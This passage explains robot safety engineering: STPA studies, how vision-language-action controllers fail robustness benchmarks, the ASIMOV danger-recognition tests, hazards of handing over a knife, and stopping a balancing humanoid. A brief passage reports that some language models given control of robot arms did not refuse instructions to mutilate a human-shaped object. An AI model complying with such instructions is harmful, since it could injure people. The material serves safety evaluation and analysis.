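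Published analyses of other robots show what STPA can find and how much its results depend on the analyst's choices. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) examined a heavy-load arm on a mobile base. The base drives itself between tasks, stands still while the operator guides the arm to pick something up, and moves sideways with the operator during drilling.

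Adriaensen and colleagues found that a safety stop can hide another error. If the base has selected the wrong mode or received a wrong position signal, the stop keeps it still, and the operator may think it is in the mode where it normally stands still. The error becomes apparent only when the stop ends and the base unexpectedly starts moving. They propose that the arm should move freely in the picking mode but lock during a safety stop, so that the operator can feel the difference.

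This would be easy to miss in a component-by-component analysis, since the stop itself works correctly. But Adriaensen and colleagues limited their study to the controller of the mobile base. The controller's process model records whether the operator is close or far, and moving or stopped. They require the robot to detect when someone is too close, but they don't include a case in which the operator is close and the sensor detects nobody, so their analysis gives little help with misrecognition.

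Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with guidewords such as "early", "late" and "omission" in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Their robot has two arms that support patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation keeps staff from holding them. Many of the hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing or misunderstandings of what the robot was doing, rather than from broken components. This agrees with Negri's results. However, both teams used methods intended to find such hazards, so the lists can't be used to estimate what share of real accidents has these causes.

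Lesage points out that STPA has no criterion for when a list of unsafe actions or causes is complete, and that combining every command with every category produces more entries than a team can readily review. An analyst therefore cannot be sure of having found everything. If Negri's analysis had left out yellow vests, nothing in the method would have shown the omission.

### AI that carries no safety rating

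Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver can control it. If the combination is low enough, the component needs no safety rating and ordinary quality management is sufficient. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026) that AI components in this category still need a hazard analysis.

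One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, which the car identifies partly through learned perception. If the software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, it offers the feature. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle. The situation is rare and the driver remains responsible, so the hazard gets no safety rating. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because people could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

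The example supports further analysis, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk is too high. One could also argue that the original rating was too lenient. If the assessors had put a driver with no hands on the wheel in the worst category for controlling the car, the same table would have given the hazard the lowest safety rating instead of none.

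Warehouse robots fall under different standards, but the argument also applies well to the software that assigns them to zones. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, an AI version of this software would probably belong at usage level C, even if its developers regard it as a productivity tool. It would be outside the safety function but able to affect it, because each robot it sends into a crowded zone may lengthen the time all the others need to stop for a person.

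## Vision-language-action controllers: behaviour outside the tested tasks

Negri could work through the Amazon robot's commands one by one because the robot has a narrow job. Some developers now want robots that do whatever a user asks. Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into movements.

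### From an instruction to a movement

Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* describes one such model, which takes text, images and numerical data on the robot's posture, such as its joint angles, and outputs robot actions as numbers. For a simple arm, one action might be seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move in each direction, three for how it should turn, and one for whether it should open or close.

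Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write this as

a_t ~ π(· | o_t, l).

Here l is the instruction, o_t is the robot's sensor data at time t, and a_t is the action. The model π assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the software samples one action. Developers train π on recordings of robots performing tasks, often starting from a network already trained on large collections of images and text. With that wider training, the robot may find an object that appears in none of the robot recordings.

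Longer jobs need a plan, so Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks with the user, breaks the request into steps and tracks progress, and a VLA model that turns each step into motor commands. In one demonstration, a user asked a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can and took it to the bin.

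### A task list without an end

An assessor can read a conventional robot's program to find the positions the arm will move to, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such program because the user's instruction is one of its inputs. A single room with 50 objects and 20 places allows 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 instructions using just ten verbs, and users can also rephrase instructions, combine them or bring home new objects.

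A designer could write "follows household instructions" into the use limits that ISO 12100 requires, but nobody could then identify the hazards task by task.

The rules for safe behaviour are just as hard to list. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples: a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, give peanuts to a person with a nut allergy, or point a knife at anyone. The same action can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. A demolition robot may need to pick up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing that table should leave the chainsaw alone.

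The boundary of a VLA robot is indefinite because its users decide after the sale what it does, whereas at Goseong and in Tempe someone could have written down the missing use in advance. The robot's body can also change. Parada reports that one version of the model can learn to control a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

### Moving the camera

Researchers often compare VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in slightly different positions. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements from its training.

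Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things, one at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background textures, the noise in the images and the layout of the objects. They tested ten models, four of them versions of the open-source model OpenVLA. These are the success rates of six of the ten, in per cent:

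| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
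| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Changing the camera position lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points across all ten models. Changing the starting pose lowered it by 60 points, and changing the background textures by only 23. On a real site, a cleaner could knock the camera mount and shift the camera without anyone noticing.

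A model's score in the unchanged scenes is a poor predictor of its scores in changed ones. π0 beats π0-fast by almost nine points in the unchanged scenes, but after the camera moves, π0 completes 16% of the tasks and π0-fast completes 66%. With a second camera on the robot's wrist, OpenVLA-OFT completes 60% of the tasks after the outside camera moves, compared with only 17% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks.

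### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its newer version, π0.5. In one experiment, they removed the salad dressing but still gave the usual instruction to put it in the basket. The arm moved to where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

Moving the objects reduced the success rate from over 90% to zero in some task suites. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In one suite, π0.5 completed 38% of the tasks after such shifts, and the other two completed none.

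It is less clear how much the models use the instruction. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with meaningless strings of letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well in one suite but much worse on longer tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup. A likely reason is that the task was often obvious from the picture alone in the training scenes.

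The conclusion in both papers that the models largely ignore language is too strong as a general claim. OpenVLA lost 50 points when Fei and colleagues only reworded the instructions, so the wording clearly affected its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also describe their models as very sensitive to slight rewording in one passage but as apparently stable under it in another.

### Newer models

By October 2026, the best results on these tests were much higher. The best of the ten models in LIBERO-Plus completed about 73% of tasks on average over the seven changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a new controller, with π0.5 2.1 points behind. The new controller completed 98.2% of tasks in unchanged scenes and 96.2% from a different starting pose, a change that had made most of the 2025 models fail. The developers tested their own model, and they report that moved cameras and large rearrangements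 remain a problem.

*RoboSeed* (2026) took a controller trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and ran it on 10,030 altered versions without further training. Its success rate fell from 96.75% to 80.03%. In the original suite about handling different objects, the controller had completed all 500 runs. By the statistical rule used for person detectors, that result would support a failure rate below 0.6%, but only for the conditions tested. The controller failed about one run in six in the altered versions of the same suite.

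A score also depends on which changes the testers chose. π0.5 now reaches nearly 86% on LIBERO-Plus, but its best LIBERO-PRO result with shifted objects was 38%. The two teams may not have used identically trained versions, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would have a very different idea of the model from one who saw only the second.

### Failing a task and causing harm

All of these scores come from simulation, and they measure whether the robot finished its task. In LIBERO-PRO, a run succeeds if the scene satisfies the goal at any moment before time runs out, for example if the bottle is in the basket. A run can succeed even if the arm sweeps a glass off the table on the way, and it fails if the arm stands still throughout, although standing still is usually the safest thing the arm could do. A success rate of 98% therefore doesn't mean that the robot is safe in 98% of runs or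 dangerous in the other 2%.

An arm that closes its gripper where a bottle used to be, without responding to what is there now, might also close it on a hand. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test it with a hand or a dummy. If the police described the Goseong machine correctly, the situation would be much like the one there, even though a VLA model is far more sophisticated than a palletiser.

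To measure harm directly, testers would have to record the force of every contact, the part of the body it hit, and how close the robot came to people in each near miss. They would then have to express these events as a rate per hour of work near people. Some researchers are moving in this direction. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites OopsieVerse, a benchmark that uses damage-aware simulation. *AGENTSAFE*, which presents a benchmark of hazardous instructions, criticises existing tests for focusing on the final outcome and neglecting how the robot perceived, planned and acted.

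A robot can also cause harm by successfully doing what it is told. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six general-purpose language models control of a pair of robot arms and instructed them to do dangerous things. Four of the six refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Counting refusals is a sensible test for malicious instructions, but it doesn't measure accidents that happen while a robot carries out innocent ones.

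### ASIMOV: can a model recognise a dangerous situation?

A robot that accepts open-ended instructions needs a way to reject dangerous ones. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models can identify them.

Sermanet and colleagues generated images of dangerous scenes because staging them would be unsafe. They started with ordinary video images of homes and offices. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text, proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it. The vision-language model then wrote several situations and instructions for the new picture. Another part of the benchmark used hospital injury reports. The models under test had to classify each instruction as undesirable or not, and the researchers compared the answers with people's votes. The best agreement was 84.3%, reached by a model with a set of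 automatically generated safety rules in its prompt.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the successor, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers again used injury reports, this time from about 100 American hospitals, and had a model turn them into short texts and prompts for realistic videos. Five people answered the questions about each text or video, and the researchers dropped items on which the five disagreed too much. In a third part, the model being tested receives a picture and one of the robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and has to point to objects that the robot may handle.

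| Question | Number of items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely in this text? | 319 | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| How would this action change the risk? | The same 319 | About 74% correct for the top models |
| When was the last moment to prevent the injury in this video? | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 s on average |
| Which objects can the robot handle within its limits? | 164 | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

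These models are a year old and several generations have followed, so current ones would probably score higher. The tested models were good at naming a danger but worse at predicting how an action would affect it, which a robot has to get right. Always answering "no change" to the question about actions would have scored 38%. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower in videos than in texts, by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. Small, fast versions, the kind that fit on a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

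The person and robot in the separation distance example approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so if an error of 0.75 seconds delays the robot's reaction, they end up almost 2 m closer. The reference answers are also rough, because Jindal and colleagues kept videos in which the human answers had a standard deviation of up to a second. They removed the cases that divided the raters, which makes the scoring cleaner but leaves out situations where the danger is hard to judge, and the models may find those hard too.

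Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether a planner using a VLA model refuses unsafe commands, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

### What a good answer says about the movement

A high score on text and video questions has some value. If the planner classifies an instruction as dangerous and rejects it, the robot never starts the movement. A model that can't identify a danger in a clear written description is also unlikely to do better with a live camera image.

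But these tests score the planner's answer, which does not set the path, speed or force of the movement that the VLA model produces. A planner can correctly answer that a knife should not point at a person, then send the VLA model a harmless-sounding command such as "bring the knife to the user". If most of the training recordings show a knife moving blade first, the arm may well carry it that way.

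ASIMOV-Agentic tests the planner's commands, which are closer to the robot's movement. But *ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic validates a model under test conditions without certifying a complete system or determining what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is sound, although the paper uses it to promote its own certification scheme.

Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner also halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. To use this as a protective stop, engineers would need to know how many approaches the planner missed and how late it reacted. They would also have to prevent the robot from restarting during a short gap in detection, as with the Fraunhofer detector.

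Google DeepMind doesn't offer these models as safety functions. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on them for safety-critical work, including any area where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the previous version's ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Restricting the tasks

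The builder can close the open task list by validating a fixed set of tasks in a fixed set of places and blocking everything else. This makes the task-by-task analysis of ISO 12100 possible again.

The robustness tests show that the list must include more than tasks. If it includes "puts bottles in the basket" but not the camera's position, a bumped mount can put the robot in conditions the builder hasn't validated. Testing every combination is impractical. With 20 tasks and three versions of each of the seven conditions in LIBERO-Plus, there are 20 × 3⁷ = 43,740 cases. At one minute each, running every case once takes a month. Running each 300 times without a failure, enough to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, would take about 25 years. Builders would have to test a sample or, better, bolt down the camera and start the arm from the same pose every time.

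Blocking unlisted instructions does not fully confine the robot to its tested tasks. The filter checks the wording of an instruction, but the arm may reach for an object, such as soup, whatever the wording is. The builder therefore also has to control which objects are within the arm's reach. Retraining the model for a new task means repeating the tests of the old tasks.

### Open tasks inside fixed limits

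The other approach is to treat the arm's movements as unpredictable and limit the damage they can do. A separate conventional controller caps the arm's speed and force, keeps it inside a fixed space and stops it when someone comes too close. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers this arrangement.

In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026), the founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, argues that learned behaviour no longer has a worst case that designers can bound and document under ISO 12100. He proposes a predictable safety layer with zones that grow and shrink as the robot and people move.

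Sharif is right about the tasks, but a designer can still bound the worst case physically, because the arm can reach no farther than its length and the controller can limit its speed. Moving zones require the safety layer to have reliable measurements of where people are, and if those come from a learned detector, the problem of missed people returns. Sharif also favours arrays of cheaper, varied sensors over expensive certified ones, which works only to the extent that the sensors don't miss the same people.

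Fixed limits also make an arm less useful, because one that is slow and weak enough to be harmless in any task will be too slow or too weak for many of them. More importantly, limits on speed, force and distance apply to the arm, but some hazards come from what the arm is holding.

### Handing over a knife

Suppose a user in a kitchen asks a robot to hand over a knife. A conventional controller limits the arm's speed to 0.25 m/s and its force to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg, and enforces the protective separation distance.

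The first obstacle to a handover is the required separation distance, which was 1.19 m in the earlier example with the robot moving at 1.0 m/s. At 0.25 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking force, it is still about 0.61 m. A handover requires a distance of zero, so the controller has to suspend the separation rule for the last part of the movement and rely only on limits on speed and force.

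Those limits suit a blunt gripper but not a knife. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals when spread over 5 cm² of the body. The same force produces 500 megapascals, 5,000 times as much, through the tip of a knife with an area of perhaps 0.1 mm². Low speed doesn't solve this, because at 0.25 m/s the blade travels another 2.5 cm before the arm begins to brake if the controller takes 0.1 s to register the contact.

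| Hazard | Do the conventional limits cover it? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings into the user | Yes, mostly through the speed limit | Detecting the user in time |
| The gripper presses a hand against the worktop | Largely, through the force limit | The shape of the gripper |
| The blade cuts the user at low speed | No | Recognising the knife and keeping the blade turned away |
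| The knife falls | Only partly | How the robot grips it and when it lets go |
| The user asked for a spoon and gets a knife | No | Matching the words to the right object |
| The person reaching for the knife is a small child | No | Recognising who is there and what a child might do |

The usual safe state, with the power off, can also be dangerous when the robot is holding a knife. If the gripper opens when it loses power, an emergency stop drops the knife, possibly on someone's foot. If the gripper stays closed, the user may try to pull the blade free. Which design is safer depends on what the robot is holding.

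A designer can handle some of these hazards with conventional control instead of scene understanding. If the knife always sits in the same holder and the robot always grips it by the same part, the controller can use the joint angles to calculate where the blade points and keep it away from the user's side of the worktop. But the task is then no longer open, because the builder has validated only one knife, one holder and one place. If knives are left off the list of permitted objects, they also have to be out of the robot's reach, because the tested arms readily picked up whatever stood in the usual spot.

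A simpler method is for the robot to put the knife on a tray and withdraw, with a scanner keeping the arm still while the user reaches for it. The separation distance then applies throughout, and if the robot delivers every object this way, the handover no longer depends on recognising knives. But this would not stop a child from taking a knife off the tray, and it is little use to someone who needs the robot because they can't reach that far.

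## A walking humanoid: where the certified safety chain ends

Cutting the power makes most machines safe. A robot that walks on two legs is an exception, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, four Siemens engineers (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) work out what this means for a safety function. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m and built conventional protection around it. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, where it picks up and drops a one-inch cube.

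A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side without needing to recognise people. The robot can still hurt somebody after the curtain has worked correctly.

### Stop categories

EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they slow the machine down, then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. A category 2 stop keeps the motors powered even at standstill.

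After a category 0 stop, a welding robot stays safe without electricity or a working computer. Ding and colleagues call this kind of safe state fail-passive. The G1's safe state is active because the robot has to balance while it stands still, so its motors, sensors and software must all keep working.

The engineers tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1, but category 2 seems to fit better, since the robot keeps its power while it stands. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows only categories 0 and 1. To meet category 1, a humanoid would have to end the stop in a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting.

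Stopping faster isn't always safer, because a robot that brakes too abruptly may lose its balance. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the floor, but when one foot is in the air, it must first put that foot down in the right place. Designers therefore have to base their calculations on the slower case.

### From the light curtain to the legs

Ding and colleagues divide the safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction.

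Detection consists of the light curtain, an emergency stop button and a fail-safe module that reads their signals. A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, handles evaluation. It orders the stop and blocks a restart until an operator acknowledges the stop on a control panel. Someone who has stepped all the way through the light curtain no longer interrupts it, so the operator has to look into the cell before restarting the robot, as the accident at Ottogi SF showed.

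The reaction begins with a wireless stop message sent over PROFIsafe, a protocol that uses sequence numbers and checksums to detect lost or garbled messages. Its watchdog timer, set here to at most 192 ms, makes the robot stop if valid messages no longer arrive. On the robot, a software controller receives the stop message and has the walking software bring the robot to a balanced halt.

That controller and the balancing software both run on the G1's ordinary Linux computer, which has no safety rating. If the computer crashed, the robot could lose the stop message, the watchdog and its balance together, which would be a common-cause failure.

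The G1 also stops for obstacles that its own lidar detects. The engineers leave this stopping function out of the safety argument because nobody has established its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

### Failure rates from another machine

To show how engineers would rate such a chain, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop on a conventional machine, in which two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power.

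| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per hour in the example | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Can be calculated, but no result yet |
| Evaluation | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Can be calculated, but no result yet |
| Reaction | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | No established rate |

The total for the example is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running. None of these figures describes the humanoid. The detection figure is for an emergency stop device, not a light curtain, and the evaluation figure includes an output module that is not on the humanoid cell's parts list. The figures also depend on the calculation method. Under IEC 62061, a parallel standard, the figure for the same two contactors is 7.3 × 10⁻⁹, five times as high.

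A footnote in the paper rates the external equipment at PL e, but the main text leaves the calculation to future work. The light curtain probably falls short of PL e, because it belongs to the deTec2 series, which its maker, SICK, sells as Type 2 equipment for functions up to PL c. A builder could replace it with a higher-rated light curtain, but no rated part is available for the robot's reaction.

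### How long the robot takes to stop

Ding and colleagues mark each part of the stopping time as specified in a data sheet, configured in software or measured.

| Step | Time | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain responds | 11 ms | Specified |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Configured |
| The controller completes its cycle | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
| The radio message arrives | 30 to 39 ms | Measured |
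| The watchdog reacts if no message arrives | At most 192 ms | Configured |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3 to 1.0 s | Measured |

The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 s, the sum of the slowest values with a radio delay of 39 ms. But it also sets the upper limit for the radio step at the watchdog time of 192 ms, which brings the total to about 1.27 s.

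ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective equipment, turns this time into a distance:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed of the approaching person, 1.6 m/s for walking, and T is the total stopping time. C is the intrusion distance, which equals 8 × (d − 14) mm for a curtain that detects objects of d mm. Assuming d is 30 mm, C is about 0.13 m and S is 1.6 × 1.27 + 0.13 ≈ 2.2 m. This is longer than the shorter side of the cell, so the light curtain may have to stand well outside the area where the robot works.

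The robot may also be walking towards the person. For this the paper has a formula but no result:

reaction distance = v × T + braking distance

Here v is the robot's walking speed. The formula counts the braking phase twice, because T already includes it, but the error is on the safe side. At an assumed 0.5 m/s, braking evenly over one second, the robot would cover about 0.4 m, while the formula gives 0.9 m.

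Neither calculation allows for a fall. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a larger humanoid, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it fell over, it could hit someone almost 2 m from its feet.

### Twelve stops without a fall

The engineers planned eight test scenarios, including people entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or drops it. They report trial results for only one, the loss of communication. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the fail-safe controller, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 s. The slowest stop took longer than the paper's worst case of 1.1 s.

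The robot did not fall in any of the 12 stops, which is encouraging, but this shows only with 95% confidence that it falls in fewer than about 22% of such stops. The paper gives no fall rate for when a person walks in, which is the event the light curtain is there to detect.

### The boundary of the safety function

Suppose the balancing software lets the robot fall once in 10,000 stops, and people crossing the light curtain trigger two stops an hour. The robot would then fall 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is too often even for PL a. If detection and evaluation had the failure rates of the Siemens example, they would add 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about 0.003% of the fall rate, so replacing the light curtain with a perfect person detector would make no noticeable difference.

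If the robot stops twice an hour, it can fall at most once in two million stops to reach PL d. Showing this by testing alone would take about six million stops without a fall, which would last more than 11 years at one stop a minute.

In this robot the balancing software does the braking, so the boundary of the safety function has to include that software, the tilt sensors, the leg joints and the battery. The function also continues after the robot has stopped, because the robot has to keep its balance while anyone is within reach.

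Ding and colleagues locate the gap at the interface between the software controller and the balancing software. The controller can request a balanced halt, but the balancing software is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails to perform one. A usable specification for this interface would state how quickly the robot must stop, from what speeds, in which phases of a step, on what floors and with what loads.

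An earlier version of Digit had a related problem. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World reports that this controller provides safety functions at PL d. The rating alone doesn't show how reliably Digit keeps its balance during the stop.

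Better onboard computers would close part of the gap. NVIDIA says its IGX computer has hardware that collects errors and reports them to a separate safety processor. Such hardware could detect a computer crash, but it can't be used to determine how often balancing software runs as programmed and still lets the robot fall.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

One remedy is a learned monitor that estimates, many times a second, whether the robot could still stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) built one for a G1 that carries objects from a conveyor. They recorded the robot's posture and position during real runs, replayed these states in a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted whether it succeeded. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome.

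On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of the unsafe states, about one in 17, and raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. In most of the failed stops in simulation, an arm hit something while the legs stood still, so the results provide less evidence about falls than the title suggests.

When Sun and colleagues raised the floor friction in the simulator, the share of states from which a stop failed rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the share of those states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A new floor covering could therefore make both the stop and the monitor less reliable.

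Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor satisfies SIL 2 because it can recognise more than 99% of unsafe states. IEC 61508 connects SIL 2 with a success rate of 99% to 99.9% only for protection that has to act no more than once a year. For protection that acts more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The monitor also exceeded 99% only in simulation, at a setting that rejected 38% of the safe states. Three of the four people who wrote the Siemens study also worked on this paper, and they later concluded, more cautiously, that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but doesn't provide a failure rate that an assessor could certify.

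The monitor triggers a stop when it predicts that a stop would probably fail. This helps only if the prediction comes early enough for the stop still to succeed.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a second option. Two networks predict whether it can stop upright. If either predicted at any of the last five control steps (a tenth of a second) that it can't, the robot switches to damping, in which its joints only resist movement as it goes down.

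In simulation, the stop worked from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall, and the networks wrongly approved 31 of these. They also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would fall 2,288 times with the monitor and 797 times without it. The monitor is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less dangerous to a bystander than an undamped one, and Long and colleagues did not measure how hard either kind of fall would hit a person. For the recorded human movements, which were unlike the training data, the two networks together approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

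The researchers also ran 150 trials on a real G1, with 30 for each of five movements. The robot failed to stop upright one to three times in each of the three easiest movements and 28 times in the hardest. These counts are not fully independent of the networks being tested, because the researchers had not recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from those networks' output.

A speed limit may be the simpler measure. In the simulation with human movements, more than 94% of stops from speeds below 2 m/s succeeded, and the success rate dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. A factory robot could walk much more slowly than 2 m/s.

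### Collapse, wheels and fences

Neura Robotics, a German company, accepts that its 80 kg humanoid may fall and tries to control the fall. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in Mint. This should shorten the distance at which the robot can hit someone, though it wouldn't help a person kneeling at its feet. Reger's description doesn't make clear how the collapse works. If it relies on springs or on the resistance of unpowered motors, it would be close to a fail-passive safe state. If it needs working software to fold the legs in the right order, it has the same gap as the G1's balanced halt.

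Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, moves aside or waits when it detects someone at a distance, and may lower itself into a sitting position when the person comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. A seated robot could lose power without toppling, but sitting down takes time, and the robot has to keep its balance while it does so. The response also depends on detecting the person, which Digit 5 does with vision-based sensors and AI, so its builders also have to deal with misrecognition. These are the company's plans for a robot that should reach its first customers in the first half of 2027.

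A wheeled base that stands by itself removes the balance problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots into such a base. Its co-founder told the Journal that the robot "will not fall", which slightly overstates its stability, since a long arm with a heavy load can tip a base on a slope. But engineers can calculate the tipping point, and below it the robot can use ordinary contactors to cut its power. The base can't climb stairs or step over a cable, and it doesn't protect anyone from the arms. The roboticist Melonee Wise points out in Tech Briefs that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a robot with arms is there to handle things.

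The most dependable remedy today is to keep people away. Agility's robots at a car parts factory work inside a Plexiglas enclosure. With a barrier that the robot can neither topple over nor break, a fall mainly results in repair costs, and nobody needs a failure rate for the balancing software. As at Goseong, the barrier doesn't protect a technician who has to go inside. The robot would need to sit, lie down or hang from a support before the technician could lock its power off.

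The wheeled base is the better choice for a factory that needs only arms and mobility, because it restores a safe state that can be rated under existing standards. Where legs are essential, the safety case can rely on a barrier. The monitor and the controlled collapse reduce the damage from falls, but neither is ready to replace the barrier.

### ISO 25785-1

No published safety standard fits the Siemens cell. BSI explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes industrial robots that need active balance, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and that research lagged in adapting the key safety standards.

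ISO is developing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, which defines them by balance rather than shape. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry could hardly agree on what a humanoid is.

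The scope excludes robots in homes and in places open to the public, as well as robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. According to ISO, Part 1 covers the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover integrating it into an application. The fail-safe controller and the light curtain in the Siemens cell probably belong to Part 2 and the balancing software to Part 1, so both parts will need to address the interface between this equipment and the software.

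ISO approved the project in May 2025, and Franklin gave May 2028 as the approximate publication date. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it by February 2026. The committee draft was out for consultation in June and still under review in September. A vote by the member countries will follow. DIN lists a parallel European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, begun in January 2026.

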